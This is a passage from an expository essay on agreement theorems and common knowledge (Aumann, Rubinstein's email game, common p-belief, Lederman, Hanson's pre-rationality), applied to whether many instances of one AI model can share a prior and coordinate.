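MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

bits. The cost of different priors is thus proportional both to how far apart they are and to the number of states, and it disappears when ν is zero. In slides for a talk in June 2026, Nayebi noted that D is usually exponentially large in practice. Thirty yes-or-no features already give over a billion states.

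Nayebi's agents are fully rational, their messages arrive intact, and their partitions are common knowledge, so each agent knows what every other agent would have learned in any state. Nayebi argues that whatever is hard under these conditions can only be harder in practice, and concludes that people should try to align AI systems with a short list of values, since each added value increases the communication required. This is a reasonable use of the lower bounds, though they describe worst cases and ordinary questions may require much less communication. Agents who do share a prior and talk through a central agent can also do better, since Aaronson's bound for them grows in proportion to N rather than N².

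### When the agreed answer is right

As the two coins showed, agents can agree quickly because neither knows anything useful alone. Suppose Anna and Ben each hold n yes-or-no facts, and f assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each combination. Each person's facts leave so many combinations open that both estimates of f will be close to its average. They agree almost at once, but would have to exchange on the order of n bits to find the value of f even to within 0.1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the accuracy of the agreed estimate among the questions that Aaronson's result left open.

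Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner gave one answer in 2023, which depends on whether two people's evidence is *substitutable*. The value of a piece of evidence is how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. Two people's evidence is substitutable if each piece is worth no more to someone who already has the other piece than to someone who doesn't. Anna's search for a glove is worth 0.042 by itself, and 0.012 to someone who already knows whether Ben picked up a signal. In the two-coin example the evidence is not substitutable, because one coin is worth nothing by itself and 0.25 to someone who has seen the other.

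Suppose Anna and Ben reach common knowledge of a shared estimate, and their evidence remains substitutable whatever they have said so far. Anna's estimate must then be the same for every observation she could have made that fits the conversation, so her evidence would not improve the estimate of someone who had heard only the conversation. Because the evidence is substitutable, it would not improve Ben's estimate either, so his is already the one their pooled information supports. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner also proved an approximate version, in which agents who nearly agree have estimates close to the pooled one.

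Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, describe this condition as strong. They consider *weak learnability* the least demanding condition in earlier work that makes agreement accurate. It requires, roughly, that whenever the combined evidence would improve on the current estimate, one agent's evidence alone would improve on it at least a little. The two-coin example does not meet this condition either.

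Bedaywi and colleagues' own model applies to agents with identical goals. Anna and Ben each make an observation and exchange messages. A third person, Charlie, hears the messages and chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward, between −1 and 1. The *communication complexity* of the problem, CC, is the smallest number of bits that could lead Charlie to the best action under any protocol, even one that is hard to find. The researchers proved that in some problems Anna and Ben agree immediately on what Charlie should do, but the reward is at most 2^(−CC/2).

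A larger version of the two-coin example shows how this happens. Anna and Ben each toss five coins, and Charlie has to say whether each pair matches. The reward is 1 if all five answers are right and 0 otherwise. Neither Anna nor Ben can learn anything about which pairs match from their own coins alone. If both recommend "all match" by default, they agree immediately and never change their minds, and Charlie is right one time in 32. Ten bits, five from each of them, would guarantee success, and no protocol can guarantee it with fewer, so CC is 10 and 2^(−CC/2) is exactly 1/32. With ten coins each, Charlie would be right about one time in a thousand.

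Agents could keep talking until their agreement is permanent. Bedaywi and colleagues call this *lasting agreement* and proved that it always secures a reward of at least 2^(−CC/2), though the coins show how small that can be. Lasting agreement can also take very long to reach. In some problems where a small, fixed number of bits would be enough, agents who each have n possible observations need order n rounds. If n is a million, they need on the order of a million rounds, even though either agent could report its whole observation in 20 bits.

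They propose designing the messages around the decision instead of aiming for agreement. Their algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into classes so that treating all observations in a class alike barely changes the expected reward of any action. Each agent then reports only its class. This comes within ε of the reward that the best short protocol could achieve, using a number of bits that depends on CC and ε but not on n. The number grows exponentially with CC, and they show that some such growth is unavoidable for any protocol that computers can find efficiently, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

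### Copies that exchange short summaries

Suppose a thousand instances of one model are working on a problem and send each other only their conclusions, each with a probability. If they share a prior, they can reach agreement however much text each has read, and a central instance that collects and returns estimates keeps the number of messages manageable. If they don't share a prior, Nayebi's lower bound suggests that the communication needed will rise with the number of possible states, which is too large to count when instances read long documents. In both cases, these figures are for a single question, and the instances must interpret each other's probabilities about as well as a Bayesian would, or at least be well calibrated.

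Whether they should trust the result depends on how they divided the work. If each instance tests the same program on a different random sample of inputs, their evidence is largely substitutable, and a central instance loses little by seeing only a short report from each, as long as the reports include the sample size. If each reads a different part of the program and the fault lies in how two parts interact, all thousand may report that their part looks fine, like the two instances with the server logs and the code changes. This second case is likely to be common, because dividing a large job into parts is one of the main reasons for running many copies.

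A short summary can still work if its author knows which details will matter when someone combines it with the others. Bedaywi and colleagues' algorithm finds such summaries, but it needs a complete table of what each agent might observe, how likely each combination of observations is, and what every action would be worth in each case. Nobody can write that table for an instance whose observation is a hundred pages of text. Bedaywi and colleagues point out that a single AI assistant with limited context faces the same difficulty when it has to choose which findings from its earlier work to keep. If it leaves out the wrong detail, it may later agree entirely with its notes and still be unable to find the fault.

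## What happens when knowledge is not quite common

Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge. Later models of dialogue meet this requirement by assuming that every announcement arrives and that everyone knows it has. Anna's radio sometimes drops a message, which is enough to break the assumption.

The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but he can't count on the second to join him until he hears back, and the second can't count on the first until he knows that his reply arrived. More confirmations don't help. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough to make both attack, and take the smallest such number.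 Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other must then attack without it too, so one message fewer would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. Therefore, generals who insist on never attacking alone can never attack.

Delays cause the same trouble even when every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one minute, and nothing in it shows when Anna sent it. If she sends it at noon, she knows by 12:01 that Ben has it. But Ben might receive it at 12:01 and think she has only just sent it, in which case she wouldn't be sure he had it until 12:02. So Anna can't be certain until 12:02 that Ben knows that she knows he has it, and each further round takes another minute. If the message carried a time stamp and both had accurate clocks, its arrival would be common knowledge at 12:01. But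 that depends on a guaranteed maximum delay, which the internet doesn't offer.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people who can accept a small risk need not manage better than the generals, who want a guarantee. In our version of the game, the hiker is either on the path or, less likely, stuck on a ledge. Anna and Ben each choose whether to search the path or climb to the ledge. Bringing the hiker down takes two people, and climbing alone is dangerous.

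| | Hiker on the path | Hiker on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both search the path | M each | 0 each |
| Both climb | 0 each | M each |
| Only one climbs | −L for the climber, 0 for the other | −L for the climber, 0 for the other |

L is larger than M, and both are positive. Only Anna can see where the hiker is. If he is on the ledge, the radios automatically exchange messages, with hers sending Ben the first, his confirming it, hers confirming the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of failing to arrive, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Anna and Ben each see how many messages their own radio has sent, then choose an action.

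Let M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, and let the hiker be on the ledge with probability 0.3. The radios then send 100 messages on average before one fails. Assume Anna searches the path whenever she sees the hiker there.

Suppose Ben has received nothing. Either the hiker is on the path (probability 0.7), or he is on the ledge and the first message failed (probability 0.003). Anna is almost certainly on the path, so Ben searches the path.

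Suppose Anna has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either her message failed, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Ben's reply failed, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. Given the silence, the first is slightly more likely, at 0.5025, and in that case Ben is searching the path. If she climbs, her expected payoff is at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. She gets 0 if she stays on the path, so she stays, even though she knows the hiker is on the ledge.

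If Ben has received one message and nothing since, he reasons as Anna did. More likely than not, his reply failed and Anna is in the position just described, where she stays on the path, so he stays there too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Rubinstein concluded that the players never climb, however small ε is and however many messages get through, although they would both climb if the hiker's position were common knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, the conclusion also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

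### The same game with one shared payoff

Rubinstein's players don't have identical goals. When one climbs alone, the climber loses L and the other loses nothing, so a player can always avoid a loss by staying on the path. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben both lose L whenever only one of them climbs. The calculation that follows is our own.

In one plan, Anna acts on what she sees, and Ben climbs if he has received at least one message. The plan is stable if neither would ever do better by departing from it alone. This is easy to check in most cases. If Ben has a message, he knows Anna is climbing, so he should climb. If he has none, the hiker and Anna are probably both on the path. If Anna has received a confirmation, she knows Ben is climbing.

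The difficult case is again the one in which Anna has sent one message and heard nothing. The odds that her message failed, rather than his reply, are 1 to 1 − ε. Weighting the outcomes by these odds, climbing is worth M(1 − ε) − L and staying on the path is worth −L(1 − ε), because Ben may now be climbing alone and she shares the loss. She should climb if

M(1 − ε) − L ≥ −L(1 − ε), which simplifies to M(1 − ε) ≥ εL.

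With our numbers this is 0.99 ≥ 0.02. Anna still expects to lose about 0.51 if she climbs, but she now expects to lose 0.99 if she doesn't. When one message in a hundred fails, the plan is stable unless the loss from a mismatch is more than 99 times the value of success. Its average payoff is 0.991, compared with 0.7 if they always search the path.

So the chain of reasoning that keeps Rubinstein's players off the ledge breaks when they share a payoff. But they may still never climb, because always searching the path is also stable. If Ben never climbs, Anna only does harm by climbing. The calculation also assumes that someone has written a plan and that both of them have it. They can agree on the plan in person before they set out, but if they have to do it by radio, they face the generals' problem again. A mistake here does much more harm than a dropped message, because if Anna follows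 the plan and Ben has never heard of it, she climbs alone every time the hiker is on the ledge. An operator could put the same plan into the instructions of every instance of a model, but each instance would still need some reason to think the others had received it.

They also need similar beliefs about how reliable the radio is. For M = 1 and L = 2, the plan is stable only if ε is at most 1/3. If Anna thinks half of all messages fail and Ben thinks one in a hundred does, then when his reply doesn't arrive, she stays on the path while he climbs, even though they want the same thing and both have the plan.

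The confirmations cause much of the coordination failure in the original game. Suppose the payoffs are the same as Rubinstein's, but Anna's radio sends a single message and no reply is possible. Climbing is now worth M(1 − ε) − εL to her and staying is worth 0, so the plan is stable under exactly the same condition, even for players who care only about themselves. She can act on the 99% chance that her message arrived because she isn't expecting a reply, so silence gives her no reason to doubt it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players coordinate as long as the chance of a failed message is below a limit set by the payoffs.

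### Common p-belief

The game suggests that the length of a chain of "knows that" is a poor measure of how close people are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a better one, *common p-belief*, which replaces "knows" at every level with "believes with probability at least p".

Common p-belief can be formally defined without an infinite list of levels of belief. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when an evident p-belief event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

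Without confirmations, Anna sends a single message. When it arrives, Ben is certain that it has, and Anna gives its arrival a probability of 0.99. Its arrival is therefore evident 0.99-belief, and it is common 0.99-belief that the hiker is on the ledge. With confirmations, this is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, even after a thousand messages. Any candidate for the evident event has an earliest point in the exchange at which it holds. At that point, one of the two can't tell whether the exchange stopped there or one message sooner, and thinks sooner is more likely. That person therefore gives the event a probability below 1/2.

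Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, found another limit of finite chains. If two people have different priors but treat the same states as possible, then in finite models their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any given finite level could exactly match those of two people with a common prior.

Monderer and Samet also proved an approximate version of Aumann's theorem. If two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors can't differ by more than 2(1 − p). For p = 0.95, the limit is 0.10. In *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996), Neeman halved this limit to 1 − p, or 0.05 for the same p, and showed that no smaller limit holds in general.

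His proof follows the original closely. In the exact theorem, Anna's and Ben's posteriors are both averages over the same set of states, S. Here each is an average over the states in which that person p-believes the evident event. These two sets differ, but their overlap makes up at least 95% of each. Let m be the probability of the event in question within the overlap. The rest of Anna's set, at most 5%, could lie entirely inside or outside that event, so her posterior is between 0.95m and 0.95m + 0.05. Ben's is in the same range, so the two posteriors differ by at most 0.05.

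Neeman's example reaches the limit. For p = 0.95, it is equivalent to drawing one of 21 numbered tickets. Anna learns only whether the ticket is number 21, and Ben learns only whether it is number 1. Each then estimates the probability that the ticket is not number 21. If it is number 7, Anna assigns probability 1. Ben can rule out only number 1, so he assigns 19/20, or 0.95. Anna can't rule out number 1, in which case Ben would assign probability 1, but she is 95% sure that he assigns 0.95. He is likewise 95% sure that she assigns probability 1. Their posteriors are common 0.95-belief, and they differ by 0.05.

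### Lederman's four assumptions

Aumann stated his theorem with two conditions, a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argued that the proof uses four more. It must also be common knowledge:

- which prior the agents share;
- that each of them updates by conditionalization, which means applying Bayes' rule to everything they have learned;
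- that if one of them knows something, she knows that she knows it;
- that each of them updates only on truths.

These come in at the step of the proof that adds up Ben's cells, which uses his posterior in every cell of S, including cells he isn't in. The theorem therefore depends on what Ben would have believed if he had seen something else, so it isn't enough for him to have the right prior and reason correctly about what he did see. The usual argument for a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence should hold the same beliefs. Lederman pointed out that this supports the claim that they share a prior, but not the claim that they have common knowledge of which prior it is.

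In one of Lederman's examples, Anna and Ben each give a probability that a die roll is even. Anna learns whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and Ben learns whether it is low, {1, 2, 3}, or high, {4, 5, 6}. Anna's prior treats all six numbers as equally likely, so she always says 1/2. When the roll is low, Ben has the same prior and says 1/3. If he also had that prior when the roll was high, he would say 2/3, and his answer would reveal what he had learned. But when the roll is high, his prior makes a 5 four times as likely as any other number, so he says 1/3 then too.

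Suppose the roll is 1. Anna and Ben have the same prior, and both have updated correctly on true evidence. Each would have announced the same probability whatever the roll, so it is common knowledge that Anna's is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Both also know that they share a prior. But Ben thinks the roll might be 3, and if it were, Anna would think it might be 4, in which case Ben's prior would differ from hers. So Ben doesn't know that Anna knows they share a prior, and this is enough to let them disagree even though each knows the other's probability.

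Common knowledge that two people share a prior doesn't guarantee agreement if they don't commonly know which prior it is. In Lederman's seven-state example, two people in this position have probabilities that remain at 2/3 and 1/2. He thinks rational people could well be in this position, for instance if the right prior depends on physical laws they haven't discovered. Two instances of a model that know they have the same weights might be in it too, since neither can work out from this what probabilities those weights would produce from a document it hasn't read.

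The second assumption fails in much the same way. Suppose Anna and Ben both start out thinking that the numbers 1 to 6 are equally likely, and each must give the probability that the number is 1 or 6. Anna learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, so she always says 1/3. Ben learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. If it is in {1, 2}, he correctly says 1/2. If it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, he should say 1/4, but he would mistakenly give the number 6 a probability of 1/2 and so say 1/2 again. When the number is 1, Ben makes no mistake, but he and Anna still disagree.

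To weaken the third assumption, Lederman describes a woman, Clarisse, who sees a rectangle from a distance and can't distinguish heights or widths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. There are six possible rectangles. If it is 10 by 10, she can narrow it down to that or 10.5 by 10.5, but if it is 10.5 by 10.5, she can narrow it down only to four. So when it is 10 by 10, she knows it is one of two, but she doesn't know that she knows this, because it might be 10.5 by 10.5, in which case she couldn't narrow it down that far. Four of the six rectangles count as extreme. Whichever one she is looking at, half of those she can't rule out are extreme, so she puts the probability that it is extreme at 1/2. Walter, who can't see it at all, puts it at 2/3. The adding-up step fails because the sets of rectangles Clarisse can't rule out overlap, so the sum counts the middle rectangles several times.

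Clarisse doesn't have to be in this state herself for the two to disagree. Lederman adds two equally likely outcomes in which a card tells her that the rectangle is either 10 by 10 or 10.5 by 10.5. With the card she knows what she knows, and she still says 1/2, while Walter now says 5/8. Aumann's partitions also imply that people who don't know something know that they don't, but the theorem holds without this. As *Contra Common Knowledge* notes, the theorem still requires that what people know is true and that they know what they know.

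Lederman's example for the fourth assumption is the simplest, and he considers it perhaps the most intuitive. Anna is certain that the hiker is in the north, and would have been certain wherever he was. Ben has no evidence and gives each valley a probability of 1/2. The hiker is in fact in the north, so neither believes anything false. But Ben can learn nothing from Anna's certainty, because he thinks she might be wrong. An instance that has read a confident but unreliable report could be in Anna's place, and one that knows such reports circulate could be in Ben's.

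Lederman's examples show that sensible people can openly disagree even if they share a prior. Lederman was answering an argument that the economist Stephen Morris had described as perhaps the most compelling one against common priors. According to that argument, sensible people, such as jurors after a long trial, must have different priors because they openly disagree, which the theorem seems to rule out for people who share a prior.

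### Whether approximate agreement is enough

A defender of the theorem can reply that these examples rely on failures that are quite likely. In the die example, Ben's prior would be different for half of all rolls. Failures can be made rarer in the example with 21 tickets. Suppose that Anna would wrongly stay certain even if someone told her the ticket was number 21, and that Ben would wrongly stay at 0.95 even if someone told him it was number 1. Each person's answer is now the same whichever ticket is drawn, so their answers are common knowledge. If the ticket is number 7, neither has made a mistake, and we have another example of the kind Lederman describes. But each would go wrong on only one ticket in 21, and their answers differ by only 0.05.

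Neeman's bound explains why. It applies whenever it is common p-belief that both people have the posteriors that the shared prior and their evidence require, even if they would have had other posteriors in some unlikely state. In the die example with a roll of 1, this is common p-belief only for p up to 2/3, so the bound on the difference is 1/3. The actual difference is 1/6. The same holds for Anna's unreliable certainty. If Ben saw only a 1% chance that she was wrong, his posterior would be 0.99 and hers would be 1.

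*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends results like Neeman's to state spaces of any size. Suppose each person can identify an event with errors that amount to at most a fraction δ of the event's probability, and the two posteriors have their stated values in all but at most a fraction ε of the event. The posteriors then differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1. If δ and ε are both 0.05, the limit is about 0.14.

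Another of their theorems is easier to relate to practice because it depends only on how well each person can predict the other's estimate. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question, each can predict the other's probability with a typical error (root mean square over all states) of 0.01. Their probabilities then typically differ by no more than 0.1. Pawlowitsch and colleagues also cover people who keep exchanging estimates over a noisy channel.

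This seems to me a good reply when the failures are rare, and two instances that could predict each other's estimates this well would have little left to disagree about. But common p-belief requires high confidence at every level at once, and in Rubinstein's radio example even a thousand successful confirmations may not provide it. The theorems also use a single prior to measure each failure's probability, and Pawlowitsch and colleagues assume that both people update correctly on that prior in every state. If the agents don't share a prior, the bounds don't apply.

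## Whether identical agents share a prior

Most of the results so far require a common prior, and we have simply assumed that Anna and Ben have one. Economists have argued for decades about whether rational people must share a prior. The question arises even for copies of one model, which look like the easiest case because their weights are identical. Weights only turn one text into another, and they amount to a prior only under further conditions.

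### Arguments for and against

The game theorist John Harsanyi and Aumann both held that people's beliefs should differ only when their information differs. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, illustrate the appeal of this view with two jurors. It would be disturbing if the jurors' honest opinions of a defendant's guilt depended on personal traits unrelated to the crime. Neither juror would normally have reason to think those traits made his opinion more accurate than the other's.

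Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. Their standard theory of choice, which comes from Leonard Savage, derives both a utility function and a set of probabilities separately for each person.

In the most permissive version of this view, a prior just summarizes how someone behaves, and no prior is more rational than another. But evidence seldom settles a question completely, so if every prior is acceptable, almost every belief is too. Cowen and Hanson add that we could treat one person at different moments as different agents. If each of these agents could have its own prior, the person could say almost anything from one minute to the next and still count as rational.

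Most people want at least a person's earlier and later selves to share a prior. If the reason is that the earlier self is the immediate cause of the later one, the same reasoning applies to parent and child and, repeated across generations, implies that all humans share one prior, which few people would accept. The argument fits instances of a model much better, because they all start from the same weights, with no generations of mutation and upbringing in between.

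Another objection is that the word "prior" may not refer to anything. Aumann's framework suggests a time before the agents received their evidence, but in many situations there was no such time, and we have only the agents' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, attribute this doubt to several economists, including Faruk Gul, who published *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). Aumann replied to Gul the same year, arguing on the same grounds as in the example of the jurors that agents must share a prior if it is common knowledge that they are all rational.

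Copies of a model have something like a stage before they receive any private information, because their weights exist before any instance has read anything. Agents in general have no such stage, but the common prior assumption can still be given a meaning for them.

### A test by bets

Suppose Ben will pay Anna an amount that depends on the true state, where a negative amount means she pays him. If they have a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain. If it were, the mean payment over S would have to be both positive and negative, by the same averaging as in Aumann's proof.

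The converse also holds when the number of states is finite and nobody rules out a state that fits their evidence. If no common prior could have produced the agents' current beliefs, there is a bet that they commonly know to favour both of them. In *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, Samet (1996) credits this result to Morris, Yossi Feinberg, and Bonanno and Nehring.

For example, suppose Anna thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Ben has a signal, whether or not she has found a glove. Ben thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Anna has a glove if he has a signal, but only a 1/5 chance if he doesn't. No single prior fits all of these probabilities. Anna's make "glove and signal" as likely as "glove only", and "signal only" as likely as "neither". Ben's first makes "glove and signal" as likely as "signal only". All four cases would then be equally likely, so Ben's probability without a signal would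 also have to be 1/2, not 1/5.

The following bet exposes the conflict.

| What they found | Ben pays Anna |
|---|---|
| Glove and signal | −$4 |
| Glove only | $5 |
| Signal only | $3 |
| Neither | −$2 |

Anna expects to gain 50 cents whether or not she has a glove. Ben expects to gain 50 cents if he has a signal and 60 cents if he doesn't. Both therefore expect to gain in every state, and this is common knowledge. Aumann's theorem alone would not have revealed the problem, because there is no event for which their probabilities are both common knowledge and different.

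Samet's paper adds a test that needs no money. It can be applied to the event that the finds match, meaning that the rescuers have both a glove and a signal or neither. Anna always gives this event a probability of 1/2, so Ben's estimate of her probability is 1/2, her estimate of his estimate is 1/2, and so on. The sequence can also start with Ben. His probability is 1/2 with a signal and 4/5 without one, and Anna can't tell which, so her estimate of it is 0.65. Ben's estimate of her estimate is also 0.65, and so are all later estimates.

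Samet proved that chains like these always converge to a value that is common knowledge. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all the chains converge to the same value regardless of which agent starts. Here one chain converges to 0.50 and the other to 0.65, so the agents have no common prior.

Both tests use only what the agents believe now, so the common prior assumption has a meaning even for agents who never had an earlier stage. In principle, we could apply the tests to two instances of a model by asking each for its probabilities and for those it expects the other to give, but this would require each instance's probabilities to be stable and consistent.

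### Priors that are nearly the same

Economists often defend the common prior by warning that "anything is possible" without it, as Hellman notes in *Almost Common Priors* (2013). *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that this warning is exaggerated, and a short calculation supports that view, with one important exception.

Say that Anna's and Ben's priors differ by at most d on any event. If their posteriors for A are common knowledge, the first half of Aumann's proof still works for each of them separately. Anna's posterior q₁ is her own prior probability of A given S, and Ben's q₂ is his. It follows that

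|q₁ − q₂| ≤ d / P(S),

where P(S) is the larger of the two probabilities that they gave S in advance. If d is 0.01 and both were sure to end up in S, their posteriors differ by at most 0.01. If they gave S only a 10% chance, the limit is 0.1. If they gave it a 1% chance, there is no limit at all.

Bach and Perea's *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs* gives an example of this extreme. In our terms, Anna and Ben are both 99% sure that the hiker is in one of the two valleys. Anna gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that he went home by bus, and Ben gives it to the possibility that he went home by car. When they learn together that he isn't in either valley, Anna becomes certain that he went by bus and Ben that he went by car, although their priors differed by only 0.01. Bach and Perea warn against dismissing such cases as improbable. In a game, what players would do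 after an unexpected move can matter a great deal.

Bach and Perea mainly study the *lexicographic prior*, a ranked list of probability distributions. An agent uses the first distribution until its evidence rules out every state to which that distribution gives positive probability, then uses the second, and so on. Aumann's theorem holds for agents with identical lists. But if the lists differ at any level, there is some evidence that would leave the agents with common knowledge of different posteriors. Bach and Perea also construct lists that differ at only one level, and only slightly, yet lead to posteriors of 1 and 0.

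Lexicographic priors can therefore also hide the difference. In the example with the bus and the car, a careful questioner could have found the 1% that Anna and Ben allocated differently. With lexicographic priors, their probabilities could match on every question until something happened that both had thought impossible. Two fine-tuned versions of a model could likewise give the same answers on a set of tests but have opposite beliefs in a situation the tests didn't include.

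### Disputes about where priors came from

Robin Hanson, who doubted that copies would coordinate well, is also a leading defender of common priors. His *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) argues from what agents can believe about how they got their priors. If you learned that you believe fleas sing because an experiment altered your brain, you would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson asks whether the same applies to a prior that came from an accident of birth.

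Standard models can't express the question, since they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge from the start. Hanson therefore gave each agent a *pre-prior*, which covers both the state of the world and which priors the agents receive. An agent is *pre-rational* if its prior is what it would get by updating its pre-prior on the fact that nature handed out those particular priors. If q is Anna's pre-prior, this means that for any event E,

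q(E | Anna has prior p and Ben has prior p′) = p(E).

Suppose Anna's prior gives a 0.8 probability that a hiker survived the night and her brother Ben's gives 0.4, because she inherited a gene for optimism and he didn't. If Ben had inherited the gene instead, Anna's prior would have given 0.4. To be pre-rational, she must think the hiker's chance of survival is 0.8 if she got the gene and 0.4 if Ben did. But which sibling inherited the gene has nothing to do with whether a hiker survives years later. If she accepts that, the chance of survival is the same in both cases, and the two priors would have to be equal.

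Anna can keep her prior only by claiming that the process that produced it tracks the truth about hikers, and that any independent variation in Ben's prior does not. Ben would have to claim the reverse. So they can have different priors only if they also disagree about where the priors came from. Hanson's result requires only that each agent's own beliefs be internally consistent, and does not assume that the agents share a pre-prior.

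The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* says the argument is "not clearly right" but would strongly support common priors if it were. One can object that Anna has to use some prior to judge the process that gave her her own, so evidence that its origin was arbitrary needn't oblige her to give it up. Hanson allows the pre-prior to take account of anything she has since learned about genes or upbringing. But he still needs her to have coherent beliefs about a situation in which she would have had a different prior, and it isn't obvious that rationality requires this.

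Two instances of one model have little reason to dispute that they share a prior. They know that a single training run produced them both and gave neither a special prior. Any difference must have come later, from their contexts or from the randomness usually involved in choosing a model's words. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide which instance to tell to be cautious and which to be bold, and both instances know this. By Hanson's argument, neither should let its instruction change its estimate of the facts, since the instructions could just as easily have been swapped, even if the instruction rightly changes how it works. If the operator instead asked for caution because an earlier attempt had failed, the instruction is evidence, and both instances should take it into account once they know about it.

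### Disagreements that aren't about information

Hanson's second argument, in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), concerns two agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations that Bayes' rule requires. Each agent's estimate is what a perfect Bayesian with the same evidence would estimate, plus an error. Hanson proved that if both agree that their estimates pass certain easily checked consistency tests, they can agree to disagree about anything only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

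Roughly, suppose it is common knowledge that Anna says 0.7 and Ben says 0.4. Perfect Bayesians in their places would give estimates with the same average over S, so Anna's and Ben's errors must differ by 0.3 on average. They must then disagree about whose errors these are. An average error is the same number in every state, so they learn nothing about it from Anna's glove or Ben's signal, and their dispute is about who reasons better.

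Cowen and Hanson think that most human disagreement comes from random influences on belief, combined with each person's assumption that he reasons better than others. This assumption violates what they call *indexical independence*. How likely Anna is to be right may depend on her training, eyesight or experience, but not on her being the person the speaker calls "I".

Two instances with the same weights have few such differences. One may have had more time or read more relevant material, and both can account for that. Otherwise, neither has any reason to expect its own errors to be smaller on average. If they have read the same documents and reached different conclusions by different lines of reasoning, they should give the two conclusions equal weight.

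Cowen and Hanson similarly recommend that people who don't know which states of mind produce reliable estimates average over many of them rather than rely on their current one, because an estimate depends on a person's recent thoughts and the assumptions they happened to start from. A person can do this only by listening to others, but an operator can run the same model a hundred times and average its answers. The average will still contain any error that the weights produce every time.

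### Whether the same weights are the same prior

In one sense, a language model defines a single probability distribution over whole texts. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text given the text so far, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Each instance conditions this distribution on its own context. But the distribution is over texts, not over valleys or software faults. If an instance predicts that a report will blame the login code, that may reflect what the writers of such reports usually say rather than where the faults usually are.

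For two instances to share a prior about the world, there must be one distribution P such that each instance's probability for A, whatever its context, is P(A | the evidence in that context). This requires the context to act only as evidence, and it has several consequences that we can check:

- Two instances that read the same reports in a different order should end with the same probability.
- Rewording a report without changing its meaning should make no difference.
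- Before an instance opens a file, its probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after reading each possible version of the file, weighted by how likely it thinks each version is.
- A guess that the instance wrote down earlier should not make it more confident, since it already had the evidence on which it based the guess.

(Order and wording can be evidence in their own right, for instance if a witness tends to leave the worst news until last. The first two conditions apply when they carry no such information.)

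Two instances with the same weights could reach different probabilities from the same evidence if the order in which they read it affected the result. In the rescuers' case, the glove gives odds of 3 to 1 for the north and the signal gives 1 to 8. Bayes' rule multiplies them in either order, for a probability of 0.27. A model that overweights whatever it read last might square those odds. An instance that reads about the glove last would then arrive at 9 to 8, or 0.53, while one that reads about the signal last would arrive at 3 to 64, or 0.04. They can't close the gap by pooling their evidence, because they already have the same information. Neither can use Aumann's reasoning to work out what the other has seen from its probability, because that probability also depends on the order of reading.

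Differences like this can cost agents money even when they have identical goals and would never bet against each other. Cowen and Hanson point out that a group can avoid combinations of bets that are certain to lose money only if all its members offer the same odds. Here, an outsider could sell the first instance a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the hiker is in the north, and buy the same ticket from the second for 10 cents. Each instance thinks it has made a good trade, but the payouts cancel, so together they lose 40 cents wherever the hiker is.

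A later section describes experiments that measure how far real models depart from these conditions. In a paper presented in 2016, Hédoin proposed a less demanding way to think about what copies have in common, which replaces the usual Bayesian reading of the common prior with one based on symmetric reasoning. Copies have a strong kind of symmetry, because two instances given exactly the same context have the same probability of giving any particular answer. An instance can therefore predict what its copy would conclude from a document by reading the document itself. But this doesn't let it infer from a number alone what the copy has read, which Aumann's theorem and the later protocols require.

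### When copies ask which one they are

So far, the agents have disagreed about facts that anyone could state without using the word "I". Duplicates can also be uncertain about which of them they are. Some philosophers think this uncertainty allows even perfectly rational agents to disagree after they have shared all their evidence.

Discussions of the problem usually begin with Sleeping Beauty, a thought experiment that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to a wide audience. Researchers put someone to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if heads and twice if tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake and seems to have learned nothing new, while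 "thirders" answer 1/3.

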